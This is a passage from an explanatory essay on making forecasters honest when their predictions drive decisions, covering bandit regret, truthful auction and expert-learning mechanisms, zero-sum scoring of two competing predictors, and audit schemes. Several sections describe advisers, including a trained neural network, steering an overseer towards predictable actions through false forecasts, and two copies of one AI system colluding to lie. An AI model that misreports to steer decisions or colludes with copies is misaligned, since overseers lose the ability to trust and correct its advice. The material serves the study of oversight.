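The post suggests buying insurance to cover the large payments. Suppose the decision maker would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders. If there is only a 0.1% chance of paying out, it has to offer $10 million instead. An insurer would take on that risk for about $10,010, by the post's guess. The discussion below the post describes a way to avoid needing an insurer. Someone with 1,000 questions opens markets on all of them and announces that a random draw will cancel all but one. The total payout is then known in advance, and traders can use the same money in every market.

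An overseer could do this with 1,000 decisions, but only if it collects all the forecasts before revealing which decision is the test. If the decisions come one at a time and the 200th is the test, the adviser has no reason to be honest about the remaining 800.

Commenters also worried that manipulating a price would be cheap if nearly every bet is refunded. The post's author replied that other traders would make their bets a thousand times larger too, so correcting a false price would be as profitable on average as in an ordinary market. Another commenter doubted that traders would tie up money in markets that almost never pay when they could earn 5% on government bonds. The reply was that insurers could pool the risk so that nobody had to set aside the full sum. Nobody in the exchange had figures from a real market of this kind.

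One suggestion from the same discussion is that a decision maker can reduce the cost by giving a terrible option a lower weight in the lottery, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the prices. The author preferred equal weights because they are harder to manipulate, although whoever draws up the list could still split a favourite action into two versions and double its chance.

### The bill for checking

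The cost of checking a forecast is the number of tests times the gap, regardless of how much the overseer pays the adviser. A standard error of 0.05 on both forecasts requires 84 rollbacks at $1,000 each and 36 switches at $7,000 each, for a total of $84,000 + $252,000 = $336,000. The exploration probability affects how long the overseer waits for these tests, but not their total cost.

| Chance of a rollback | Chance of a switch | Cost per outage | Outages needed | Total cost |
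|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | $280 | 1,200 | $336,000 |
| 0.7% | 0.3% | $28 | 12,000 | $336,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.03% | $2.80 | 120,000 | $336,000 |

The probabilities in the table are in the ratio 84 to 36, so both sets of tests finish together on average. If the overseer gave the two actions equal chances and kept going until it had seen 84 rollbacks, it would also make about 84 switches and spend $672,000.

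Waiting also costs money when a forecast is wrong. If the adviser has missed the upgrade that makes the backup site work 95% of the time, each restart costs the company $1,500 more than a switch would have. With a 3% chance of switching, the first switch comes after about 33 outages on average, by which time the company has lost about $50,000. With a 0.3% chance, it comes after about 333 outages, and the loss is about $500,000. The losses could continue after that, since one success might not change the overseer's mind.

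The overseer can reduce the cost by testing when failures cost less. If an hour without service costs $1,000 at night instead of $10,000, running the same 120 tests at night costs $33,600. This works only if the actions succeed as often at night as by day.

The overseer can also spend much less if it only needs to choose the right action, not verify the whole table. To find out whether the switch is better than the restart, it doesn't need to know the switch's chance of success to within 0.05. Testing the switch five times would cost $35,000. If the switch works one time in ten, there is a 92% chance that at most one of the five tests succeeds. If it worked as often as the restart, the chance of so few successes would be less than 1%. The rollback is nearly as good as the restart, which makes it harder to judge but also makes each test cost less.

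### A long series of decisions

Over many decisions, the overseer can use the results of its tests to choose better. Researchers call such a series of decisions a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of these machines learns only about the one they play. Regret is the total value lost compared with always taking the best action.

Suppose there are T decisions and K actions, and the most that can be at stake in a decision is one unit of value. The overseer explores at a fixed rate ε, choosing evenly among the actions, and otherwise takes the action with the best estimate so far. Two things cost it value:

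- Exploration happens in about εT decisions and loses at most one unit each time, for a total of up to εT.
- Each action gets about εT ÷ K tests, so the estimates are off by about √(K ÷ εT). An overseer who trusts them can choose an action that is worse than the best by roughly that much. Over T decisions this adds up to about √(KT ÷ ε).

The total is about

εT + √(KT ÷ ε).

Raising ε increases the first part and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when ε is about 0.63 × (K ÷ T)^(1/3), and is then proportional to K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With three actions, the overseer should explore about 9% of the time in a series of 1,000 decisions and about 0.9% of the time in a series of a million. The rate has to fall as the series gets longer, because an overseer who always explores 1% of the time keeps losing a fixed amount per decision.

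Algorithms that decide what to test from the results so far do better. Ruling out an action with gap Δ takes about 1 ÷ Δ² tests, each adding Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1 ÷ Δ. If the gap is too small to detect, always taking the inferior action adds at most ΔT. Regret is highest when these two amounts are equal, at a gap of about 1 ÷ √T, where it is about √T. Exploring at a fixed rate leads to more regret because the overseer keeps testing actions that it already knows to be poor.

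Over a million decisions, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. These figures leave out constants, so they show how fast regret grows but not its size in dollars.

### What truthfulness adds

The bandit algorithms above assume that nobody has a reason to lie. Several research groups have studied how much worse the overseer does when the people or systems involved must also find it worthwhile to tell the truth.

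Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied auctions for online advertising. Each advertiser has a private value for a click and submits a bid. The platform doesn't know how often people will click on each advertisement, and it sees clicks only on the one it shows. In their model, bidding truthfully must be the best strategy whatever pattern of clicks occurs, and the platform can't use randomness.

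They prove that with two advertisers, under some mild technical conditions, the platform must keep exploration and exploitation separate. If the clicks in a round can affect which advertisement the platform shows later, the choice in that round can't depend on the bids. This is because the platform faces a problem similar to the overseer's. To set a price that makes truthful bidding worthwhile, it needs to know how many clicks the advertiser would have received with a different bid, but some of those clicks belong to rounds in which it showed the other advertisement.

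Regret is then at least of order T^(2/3), compared with √T when bidders are honest. The difference is larger if the best advertisement is clearly ahead, because an ordinary algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. For three or more advertisers, the result also assumes that one advertiser's bid can't shift a slot between two others. A simple design achieves the T^(2/3) rate by showing the advertisements in turn for free and then running an auction with the click rates it has learned.

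Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, point out that the T^(2/3) bound depends on gaps that shrink as the series gets longer. They let the platform choose a difference Δ that is too small to matter, and they don't count losses below it. The platform explores for 8K × log T ÷ Δ² rounds (when values lie between 0 and 1) and then stops learning, and the regret counted this way grows only with log T. With three actions, a million outages and a Δ of 0.10, which is $1,000, the formula gives about 33,000 rounds of exploration. For 10,000 outages it gives 22,000 rounds, more than the series contains, so the guarantee is useful only for a very long series or a large Δ.

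They also report that the bound no longer holds if truthful bidding only has to be best on average over the clicks. Regret can then be of order √T, or log T with randomised designs. However, payments under these designs vary widely, which Padmanabhan and colleagues consider a serious deterrent to using them.

The auction results don't apply directly to an overseer with one adviser. The advertisers report what a click is worth to them, each wants its own advertisement shown, and the platform has to estimate the click rates. An adviser under the weighted quadratic score reports the chances of success, and its expected score is the same whichever action the overseer takes. Honest reporting also has to maximize the adviser's score only on average, which is the weaker condition.

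*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting closer to forecasting. Several experts forecast a series of yes/no events, and each wants to raise the chance that the learner will choose it next time. Under standard algorithms, an expert can sometimes gain by lying. For example, an expert who thinks an event has a 50% chance, when all the others give it 0%, can improve its chance of being chosen by reporting more than 50%.

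Their solution treats each expert's chance of being chosen as money. The expert stakes a fixed fraction of it on every forecast and gains if its score beats the weighted average. When the learner sees every expert's forecast, regret is of order √T, as it would be with honest experts. When only the chosen expert gives a forecast, the learner has to weight the scores by inverse probability and add some uniform exploration. In that case they could guarantee only regret of order T^(2/3). In experiments with forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, their algorithms had almost the same regret as standard algorithms.

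Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, showed that for any settings of the algorithm, there is a series in which its regret is of order T^(2/3). A better proof therefore could not have given a lower order of worst-case regret. The best expert's weighted losses swing widely for much of the series, so the algorithm is slow to favour that expert. The paper leaves open whether another truthful algorithm could do better.

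*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) showed that a truthful algorithm can bring regret back to order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The paper's smallest change to the algorithm reduces each measured loss slightly, and by more when the learner was less likely to choose that expert. This makes the estimates a little biased, but the bias offsets the harm done by swings in the estimates. A second algorithm gets the same result without dividing by the probabilities. Both remain truthful because an expert's chance of being chosen next time still changes linearly with its loss.

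In the experts problem, then, truthfulness does not worsen the rate at which regret grows. But in that problem the event happens whichever expert the learner listens to, and the learner misses the other experts' forecasts. In the outage example, the overseer has all the forecasts but is missing outcomes.

For a single adviser, the weighting makes the incentives independent of the probabilities, so the overseer can use it with any bandit algorithm that gives every action a nonzero probability. Many of the best algorithms choose one action with certainty, so the overseer would have to add a little randomness to them. The total regret is then about √T from learning, plus the regret from keeping every action's probability above its floor.

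With a fixed payment cap, that second part grows in proportion to T. At a $20 cap and $1 a point, it is $400 per outage, so after 840 outages it overtakes the $336,000 bill for checking the forecasts. To keep the incentive cost growing no faster than √T, the overseer must lower the floor in proportion to 1 ÷ √T and raise the cap to match, so a series 100 times as long needs a cap 10 times as high.

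An adviser that thinks ahead might also misreport, accepting a small loss now to steer the overseer towards an action it wants to learn about. Learning from the results can sharpen its later forecasts, and sharper forecasts earn higher scores on average. Freeman and colleagues likewise prove their results only for experts who look one step ahead. For experts who plan further, they found a truthful method whose regret shrank in simulations, but only for the case where the learner sees every forecast.

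### Actions that nobody should take at random

The cost formula treats a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to losing $1,000. That is reasonable for an overseer who makes many decisions and can absorb an occasional loss, but not when a single loss could do permanent damage. Suppose a software patch has a 10% chance of destroying customer records worth $50 million. Its gap is about $5 million, so testing it in one decision in a thousand costs an average of $5,000 per decision. Testing it in one in a million lowers the average to $5, but the overseer would then have to multiply the adviser's score by a million, and if the patch were ever selected for testing, the company might not survive.

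A company that tests its own backup site bears the loss itself, but often the loss falls on someone else. To give every possible decision some chance of being made (full support), a lender would have to make some loans that everybody expects to fail and refuse some that everybody expects to succeed. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes randomisation as a hurdle for both loans and construction projects, and offers its own lending design as a counterpoint to the requirement. The people affected can sometimes agree to take part in a lottery, as patients in clinical trials do, but their consent means little unless they know roughly how much worse the inferior option might be.

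Medical researchers usually add another condition, clinical equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. In the cost formula, equipoise holds when the expected gap is close to zero, so the trials that meet this condition are the ones where exploration has a low cost.

If a trusted adviser's table gives one treatment a 0.80 chance of success and another 0.10, a doctor who has read it no longer has equipoise (real uncertainty about which treatment is better) and can't in good conscience assign patients between them by lottery. The overseer could hold the lottery before opening the table, but the doctor's duty to the patient remains even if good advice is deliberately left unread. Excluding actions according to the adviser's own forecasts, for instance by limiting the expected loss, would also let the adviser avoid being tested on an action by forecasting a bad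 result for it.

It is safer to decide, before asking for forecasts, which actions are too dangerous or unfair to test. If the overseer then never takes an excluded action, the adviser's incentives for the other rows don't change. The adviser has no reason to be honest about the excluded row, so the overseer should ignore it. But nobody will notice if the excluded action improves. Missing the upgrade to the backup site would cost the company $1,500 per outage for as long as the exclusion lasted.

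It is much worse to exclude an action from the lottery but still take it whenever its forecast looks best. Suppose the overseer handles the switch this way and still weights the scores. An honest adviser expects 0.68 points from the restart, 0.58 from the rollback, and nothing from the switch, because the overseer never takes it. The adviser can do better by reporting about 0.53 for all three actions, with the switch slightly ahead. It loses 0.57 points through the false forecasts but gains the 0.82 points available for the switch, a net gain of about 0.25. The company then switches almost every time and loses nearly $7,000 per outage.

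Lowering the reward for the switch doesn't solve this. If the overseer subtracts a full point from every switch score, the adviser expects to lose whenever the overseer switches. It would then understate the value of switching even when that was the best action, and nobody would ever test the lie. If an overseer has only one adviser and can't test an action at random, the overseer should not take that action based on the adviser's forecast.

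## How two competing predictors reduce the actions that must be tested

With one adviser, the overseer has to leave some chance of testing every action it might take on the adviser's word. Hudson relaxes this requirement by adding a second adviser. Both advisers fill in the whole table without seeing each other's forecasts. For each action, the overseer believes the more optimistic of the two forecasts, and it then takes the action that looks best. Each adviser receives its own score for that action minus the other adviser's score. (With more than two advisers, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'.)

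### Why steering stops paying

A lone adviser gains from steering the overseer to the switch because the switch is easier to predict. In the expected quadratic score, Σq² − Σ(p − q)², the first term measures that predictability. It is the same for both advisers, so the subtraction removes it. For a yes/no forecast, adviser A expects

2 × (B's error)² − 2 × (A's error)²,

whichever action the overseer takes. The table shows what happens if the advisers use the false forecasts from the earlier example, which gave the restart and the rollback a 0.05 chance each and the switch its true chance of 0.10.

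| Reports | Action taken | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Restart | 0 | 0 |
| A uses the false table, B is honest | Restart | −1.125 | 1.125 |
| Both use the false table | Switch | 0 | 0 |
| A claims 0.81 for the switch, B is honest | Switch | −1.008 | 1.008 |

At $100 a point, A loses $112.50 by using the false table if B is honest. If both advisers use it, they steer the overseer to the switch, but neither gains anything, and either could earn $112.50 by telling the truth about the restart.

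Hudson gives a medical example with the same odds. A type of patient has a 10% chance of surviving without extra care and an 80% chance with it. A lone predictor scores highest by claiming that extra care would lower the chance of survival. The hospital then withholds the extra care, and the patient probably dies, as forecast. A second predictor that gave the true figure would get the patient treated and win at least 0.98 points from the first.

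### The best action without a lottery

An equilibrium is a pair of reports where neither adviser can raise its expected reward by changing only its own report. Hudson's main theorem applies when both advisers know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the overseer takes the best action with certainty and both advisers forecast that action honestly, so the incentive cost is zero.

The proof starts from the fact that an honest adviser never expects to lose points, because nobody can beat an honest forecast on average. The two payments always add up to zero, so in equilibrium both advisers expect exactly zero. Any report that would let one of them expect more than zero rules out the equilibrium, and there are two cases to check:

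- Suppose an exaggerated forecast makes the switch look better than the restart really is, so the overseer switches. At least one adviser can then forecast the switch honestly without changing the decision, because the other's exaggeration is enough to keep the switch on top. The honest adviser wins points from the exaggerator.
- Suppose both advisers understate the restart, so the overseer does something else. Either one can report the true 0.80, which makes the overseer restart, and win points from the other.

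Neither case can be an equilibrium, so the overseer restarts. Both advisers must then forecast the restart honestly, because an error would lose them points. A small lie about the rollback, which the overseer doesn't take, doesn't change an adviser's score. For untaken actions, honesty therefore scores at least as well as any lie, but not always better.

Some overseers would rather average the two forecasts than ignore the more pessimistic one. This also works with two advisers, provided the overseer maximises expected value or has similarly consistent preferences. If both understate the restart at 0.05 and give the rollback its true 0.70, one of them can instead report 0.80 for the restart and zero for the rollback. The averages are then 0.425 and 0.35, so the overseer restarts. Averaging can fail with three advisers. If all three report 0.05 and 0.70, no single adviser can move the averages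 far enough to get the restart chosen, and the company keeps rolling back. The overseer can avoid this by picking one adviser at random and following its table.

Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule outside this zero-sum family gives the same guarantees for every set of preferences an overseer might have. Several advisers rewarded another way are therefore unlikely to become honest by accident. Rules in the family can also adjust an adviser's score by a separate amount, as long as the adviser's own report can't affect that amount.

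An overseer can choose among 10,000 possible patches without a row for each one. It can split the list in half, ask what will happen if it chooses from each half, keep the better half, and repeat, which takes 14 rounds. The advisers can work backwards, since choosing a half means eventually deploying the best patch in it. A faster method is to ask a separate predictor which patch will win, then compare that patch with all the others as a group.

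### How wrong the other forecasts can be

Large lies about untaken actions are risky because the other adviser can exploit them. Suppose A reports 0.50 for the rollback, whose true chance is 0.70. B can report just over 0.80, which makes the overseer roll back. B loses 0.02 points for its error of 0.10, but A loses 0.08 for its error of 0.20, so B scores 0.06 points more than A. A's report therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

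In the outage example, this limits the error in each forecast to the action's gap, which is the difference between its chance of success and the restart's. The rollback's chance is 0.10 lower, so its forecast must lie between 0.60 and 0.80. The switch's chance is 0.70 lower, so its forecast can be anything from zero to 0.80. The limit therefore protects the overseer from large errors about actions that are nearly as good as the restart, but not about much worse ones.

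The scoring formula also matters. Hudson points out that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an outcome that can happen, which rules that forecast out. But it would still permit a forecast of one in a million for the switch.

The limit is much tighter if some outcome is extremely valuable. Suppose a switch could conceivably save the company $1 million. B would need to move only 0.7 percentage points of probability from failure to that outcome to make the switch look as good as the restart. Because B could make such a claim, A would have to keep its forecast of an ordinary success within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth. An overseer who refused to believe the claim would lose this protection.

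Another decision rule makes honesty strictly better in every row and needs no lottery. The overseer takes an action on which the advisers disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. When both advisers know the truth, they never disagree, so the overseer always restarts. Hudson warns that this holds only if they know it exactly. If one adviser gives 0.100 for the switch and the other gives 0.101, the overseer switches and loses $7,000 in expectation.

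### Testing only the acceptable actions

A more robust way to get honest forecasts for untaken actions is to randomise among only some of them. Hudson proves that both advisers must then forecast honestly, in every equilibrium, for each action that has a positive probability. The probabilities are also the ones the overseer would have chosen if it had known the truth. Three conditions apply, along with the rule of believing the more optimistic forecast:

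- A better forecast for an action never cuts that action's probability to zero.
- A worse forecast for one action never cuts another action's probability to zero.
- If an action has no chance of being taken, changes to its forecast that leave it with no chance don't affect the other probabilities.

For the outages, the overseer could test only actions whose forecasts are within $2,000 of the best, giving each a 1% chance. With honest forecasts, it would restart 99% of the time and roll back 1% of the time. The expected loss would be $10 per outage, compared with $80 when the switch also has a 1% chance. The saving is much larger for the software patch that might destroy $50 million of customer records, because the overseer never deploys it as a test.

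Chen and colleagues' theorem for a single adviser requires the overseer to take every action with some positive probability, except those ruled out in advance. With two advisers, the overseer can use their forecasts to decide which actions to exclude, and the switch remains available if it becomes the best action. The advisers also can't rely on a shared pessimistic forecast to avoid tests. If both report 0.30 for the rollback, the overseer stops testing it, but either adviser can bring the tests back by reporting 0.70 and then win points whenever one takes place.

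However, the reward for doing so is small. The honest adviser would win 0.32 points in 1% of outages, or an average of 32 cents per outage at $100 a point. Because the scheme doesn't divide scores by the chance of a test, the overseer doesn't have to know that chance exactly, but the expected penalty for a lie shrinks along with it. An overseer worried about an adviser's outside interests would still have to raise the stakes.

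Having two competing predictors reduces only the testing needed to give them an incentive to be honest. Checking the rollback forecast still takes as many rollbacks as it would with one predictor, and an action with no chance of being taken produces no evidence.

### A small experiment

Hudson tested the zero-sum payment in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with better forecasts but giving every action some chance of being chosen.

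The adviser was another neural network. In the baseline, its training rewarded accuracy on the action taken and let it learn how its forecasts changed the decision, which gave it an incentive to steer that decision. Hudson compared this baseline with two versions of the zero-sum reward. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the network made two slightly different forecasts, with random parts of it switched off each time, and the two forecasts competed.

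The baseline became the most accurate on the actions taken, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy rose on the actions taken and across all eight, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

Hudson then took a network that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. Having it compete against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to steer, as expected, since the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between two different forecasts worked faster and led to better decisions than removing the incentive, but its advantage over competition with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

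The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, changed the scoring formula, used more than two competitors, or gave a positive probability only to actions with above-average prospects. The last variation comes closest to testing the result about partial randomisation. But the main experiment gave every action some chance of being chosen, so it didn't test the theorem about choosing with certainty. All the competitors came from a single small network in an artificial world, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings with real data.

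### When the advisers know different things

The theorems assume that both advisers know the true probabilities, or at least share the same beliefs. If one knows more, it can again profit from steering the overseer. Suppose B wrongly believes that a rollback has a 0.40 chance of working, while A knows that the chance is 0.70. If A reports just over 0.80, the overseer rolls back. A loses 0.02 points for its error and B loses 0.18. At $100 a point, A gains $16, and would gain more at a higher rate, while the company loses $1,000 in expectation.

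Averaging the forecasts doesn't prevent this. Predictor A could forecast the rollback honestly and give the restart no chance of working. The averages would be 0.55 for the rollback and 0.40 for the restart, and A would gain the full 0.18 points.

Believing the more optimistic forecast can also lead the overseer to choose the wrong action when both advisers are honest but make independent errors. Suppose they know the restart's chance of working exactly, but each is equally likely to put the rollback's chance at 0.50 or 0.90. At least one of them says 0.90 in three outages out of four, and the overseer then rolls back by mistake, at an average cost of $750 per outage. Averaging the two forecasts would reduce this to $250, because the overseer would make that mistake only when both say 0.90.

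Two copies of one model have more similar beliefs than two different models, but they also share the same blind spots. If both copies have missed the upgrade to the backup site, both report 0.10 and each receives zero, as they would if 0.10 were correct. Two different models are more likely to expose each other's mistakes, but the differences between them also let them gain from steering.

The December 2026 follow-up by Hudson and colleagues also assumes that the advisers share the same beliefs. It combines joint scoring with a contest over which outcomes the advisers should distinguish. An adviser can win a bonus in that contest by changing the overseer's decision, so the scheme gives accuracy more weight in the score whenever the two forecasts point to different actions. An adviser then loses more by lying than it gains from the bonus. The experiments use the same model for every adviser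 and test which details to show a judge, not whether forecasts of untaken actions are honest.

### Collusion and copies

The payments add up to zero, so two advisers can't raise their combined score by colluding. They might still collude for an outside gain. Suppose each would gain $200 if the overseer switched to the backup site. If both use the false table, the overseer switches and neither loses any points. Either could win $112.50 by telling the truth about the restart, but would give up the $200. To make telling the truth more profitable, the overseer would have to pay more than about $178 a point. It might have to pay even more if the advisers meet repeatedly, because an adviser that tells the truth now also loses the $200 from the next meeting.

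Hudson and colleagues suggest that a single AI system without memory can act as both predictors without any incentive to collude. The lack of memory prevents deals that depend on remembering past behaviour, but it doesn't help if the system expects its copy to reason in the same way it does. The system would then expect its copy to match any lie it told, leaving both scores at zero, so even a $1 outside gain could make lying worthwhile.

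The guarantees also apply only in equilibrium. They don't cover how two learning systems will behave before they reach one, or whether they ever will. And when the advisers disagree, the overseer has to stick to its announced rule, even if that means ignoring a warning from one of them.

### Is a simpler pair enough?

Caspar Oesterheld, co-author of *Decision Scoring Rules*, objected that you can achieve much the same with a simpler pair of advisers, where one recommends an action in return for a share of the value and the other forecasts the action's result. Unlike joint scoring, this works even if the advisers have different beliefs, but it doesn't combine what they know.

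Hudson replied that the simpler pair still requires the overseer to value outcomes. In the published paper, Hudson adds that rewarding recommendations can fail if an action changes the overseer's values or its ability to report them. Oesterheld countered that the overseer only has to value the one outcome that occurs, whereas joint scoring requires it to compare sets of probabilities for every action. That could be much harder, and it might give the advisers more room to mislead a human judge. The reply was that people choose more safely when they can see the possible outcomes than when they follow a value formula they wrote in advance.

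In the outage example, the simpler pair is enough if the company has counted the lost orders, because it then doesn't need to overrule the recommendation. Under joint scoring, the company can use the forecasts however it likes, including to decide which actions are too dangerous to test, but this freedom is useful only if the two advisers share the same beliefs.

One adviser may even be enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that an overseer who knows the smallest possible difference in value between any two actions can add a small forecasting bonus to the adviser's share. If the values of any two actions differ by at least $1,000, a 1% share differs by at least $10. A bonus that varies by less than $10 therefore can't change the recommendation, but it does reward an honest forecast of the recommended action, though the overseer still has to value the outcomes.

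Oesterheld conceded one clear advantage of joint scoring but doubted that it matters much in practice. It works even when the overseer isn't trying to maximise an expected value. For example, a tournament organiser who wants the most even match possible can't get it by paying one adviser for a recommendation, but could get it from two advisers who compete to forecast who will win.

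## How to check part of the advice without taking the action

Competition between predictors produces no evidence about actions that nobody takes. But forecasts about those actions rest on facts, and someone can look up some of those facts for much less than a test would cost. Switching to the backup site costs the company an expected $7,000, while an engineer can check in a few minutes, for perhaps $50, whether the site holds yesterday's data.

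### Splitting a forecast

Suppose a switch can work only if the backup site holds yesterday's data. The adviser's forecast of 0.10 then has two parts:

0.20 (chance that the data is there) × 0.50 (chance that the switch works if it is) = 0.10.

The overseer can check the first part on any night without switching. If the overseer uses the quadratic rule to score that part against what the engineer finds, the adviser does best by reporting it honestly. The overseer can score the second part only by switching. Without exploration, the adviser's score is therefore the same whatever number it puts there, and the guarantee of honesty covers only the checkable facts.

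Checking a necessary condition also limits exaggeration. An adviser that honestly reports 0.20 for the data can't claim more than 0.20 for the switch as a whole, because the probability of the other part can't exceed one. But the check doesn't limit understatement, and the adviser that steered the overseer to the backup site did so by cutting the restart's forecast from 0.80 to 0.05. To catch this, the overseer has to ask what would make a restart fail and then check the answer. An engineer can check whether the disk is full, but has nothing specific to inspect if the adviser says only that faults like this one rarely respond to a restart.

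*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pay for reasons as well as forecasts. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, and each earns the amount by which their report improves the supervisor's forecast. Writing out reasons takes effort, so the supervisor promises to ignore any forecast that comes without them. Honest forecasts with honest reasons are then an equilibrium. The payments depend on the outcome, so the scheme can't reward reasons about a switch that never happens. An overseer could still make a similar promise, and refuse to act on a low forecast unless the adviser names an obstacle that someone can check. The overseer would then sometimes ignore a sound judgement that the adviser can't back up.

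### Random audits

The overseer doesn't have to check every claim. Suppose the adviser would gain g dollars from a false claim, the overseer checks the claim with probability q, and a check always exposes a lie. A penalty F then costs a liar qF on average, so lying doesn't pay if

F ≥ g ÷ q.

In this example, an adviser would gain $15 from a rollback and could cause one by falsely claiming that a full disk rules out a restart. The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty, the cost of checks at $50 each, and the cost of testing the switch as often as the checks are made.

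| Chance of a check or test | Smallest penalty | Checks, per outage | Switches, per outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $25 | $3,500 |
| 5% | $300 | $2.50 | $350 |
| 0.5% | $3,000 | $0.25 | $35 |

One switch costs as much as 140 checks. A check can also prove that a claim was false, whereas a single failed switch cannot show whether a forecast of 0.10 or even 0.60 was right. If the monitoring system keeps a record of disk space, the engineer can check it the next day without delaying anyone.

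As with exploration, the overseer can reduce the cost by raising the stakes, up to the largest penalty it can impose. If that penalty is $100, the overseer has to check at least 15% of the claims, at a cost of $7.50 per outage.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a check exposes a false claim 80% of the time but also wrongly flags a true one 5% of the time. Only the difference between the two rates deters lying, so the penalty needed at a 5% chance of a check rises to 15 ÷ (0.05 × 0.75) = $400, and an honest adviser loses an average of $1 per outage to mistaken penalties. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) lets the chance of catching a lie depend on both the claim and the truth, so large lies can be easier to catch than small ones.

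A fixed penalty also punishes an adviser that was honestly mistaken. If the adviser can't be sure of the facts, the overseer should ask for the probability of each fact and divide that probability's quadratic score by q, as it does with rarely taken actions.

### Which claims to audit

Economists study this problem as costly state verification. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, a firm knows how much its project earned, but an outside investor can learn this only through an expensive audit. If the contract must specify in advance which results trigger an audit, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum without an audit when the project does well. When the project does badly, the firm defaults, and the investor audits it and accepts less.

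In Townsend's model, audits target the reports that the firm could profit from falsifying. An overseer can choose which of an adviser's claims to check in the same way. An adviser that gains from rollbacks has no reason to falsely claim that the previous version of the software is missing, so the overseer can leave that claim unchecked and look at the disk instead. Townsend also shows that auditing at random can leave both sides better off than the best fixed rule.

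Rare audits work only if the penalty can be much larger than the gain. Sometimes the overseer's only penalty is to refuse what the adviser wants, such as approval for a software patch. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) sets out two conditions for the best scheme in such cases, taken from earlier work by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman: an agent always gets what it wants if a check finds it truthful, and never does if the check finds it lied.

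These conditions require a lot of checking. Suppose the overseer approves a share p of the patches that the adviser calls safe, and checks a share q. An unsafe patch that the adviser calls safe gets through with probability p − q. If the overseer never approves a patch that the adviser admits is unsafe, the adviser gains by lying unless p = q, so the overseer has to check every patch it approves.

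### When partial checks support honest reports

A check can often rule out some lies but not others. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied what a decision maker can achieve when the available lies depend on the truth. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their main example, which takes the following form for patches.

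Each patch is bad, fair or good. The overseer wants to approve only the fair and good ones, but the adviser wants every patch approved. A quick inspection catches a claim that is two grades too high but misses one that is one grade too high.

If the overseer approves every patch that the adviser calls fair or good, the adviser will call the bad ones fair. If the overseer approves only patches called good, the adviser will call the fair ones good to get them approved, but it can't get the bad ones approved this way. The second rule gets every decision right, but only because the adviser lies about the fair patches. No rule based only on the grade can get every decision right and also keep the adviser honest.

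This is surprising given the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. Under this principle, whatever a decision maker can achieve with some scheme, it can also achieve with one that makes honesty the best strategy. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds if the decision maker can partly check what it is told. The quick inspection violates their condition, which requires that if a bad patch can pass as fair, and a fair one as good, then a bad one can also pass as good.

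Strausz shows that the overseer can restore honest reports by separating the claim from the evidence. The adviser may state any grade, and the overseer decides what evidence must accompany it. An adviser that calls a patch fair must put it through the inspection for good patches, which a fair patch passes and a bad one fails. The adviser can then admit that a patch is only fair and still get it approved.

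Without that separation, designing a scheme becomes difficult. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best scheme is NP-hard, even with only two possible decisions. This means that no known method finds it efficiently in every case. Singh and Wittman (2001) found that payments give the decision maker more options even where honest reporting breaks down.

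### Spot checks or a second opinion

An overseer with several advisers could compare their answers to reduce the number of checks, but comparison alone may not make honesty the best-rewarded strategy. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, examined this problem for courses in which students grade each other's essays. Peer prediction methods reward each grader according to how well their grades fit those of other graders. Honest, careful grading is an equilibrium under these methods, but so is grading by a superficial feature that everyone can easily see, such as the essay's length. They prove that no general-purpose method based only on the graders' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward.

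The alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a few essays. A student whose essay is among them earns a reward for agreeing with the assistant, and otherwise receives a flat amount. The smallest chance of a check that makes careful grading worthwhile is

cost of the effort ÷ extra reward for careful work when checked.

The audit formula also applies here, with the cost of effort in place of the gain from lying. If looking up the state of the backup site costs an adviser 10 cents of computing, and a careful answer earns $2 more than a guess when an engineer checks it, a 5% chance of a check is enough to cover that cost.

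Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer comparison never reduces the number of checks needed for any of the general-purpose methods they knew of. Suppose two advisers both guess from the backup site's poor reputation, and the overseer pays them for agreeing. An adviser that looked up the facts would spend 10 cents and risk losing its reward for agreement, so the checks have to outweigh both. If the pay between checks is flat, the checks have to outweigh only the 10 cents.

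The comparison assumes that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the reports, and that the overseer cares about the number of checks but not about how much reward it gives. The second assumption suits AI systems, whose rewards are often numbers used in training. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, dropped the first assumption and improved on earlier schemes by letting the reported grades influence which essays are checked.

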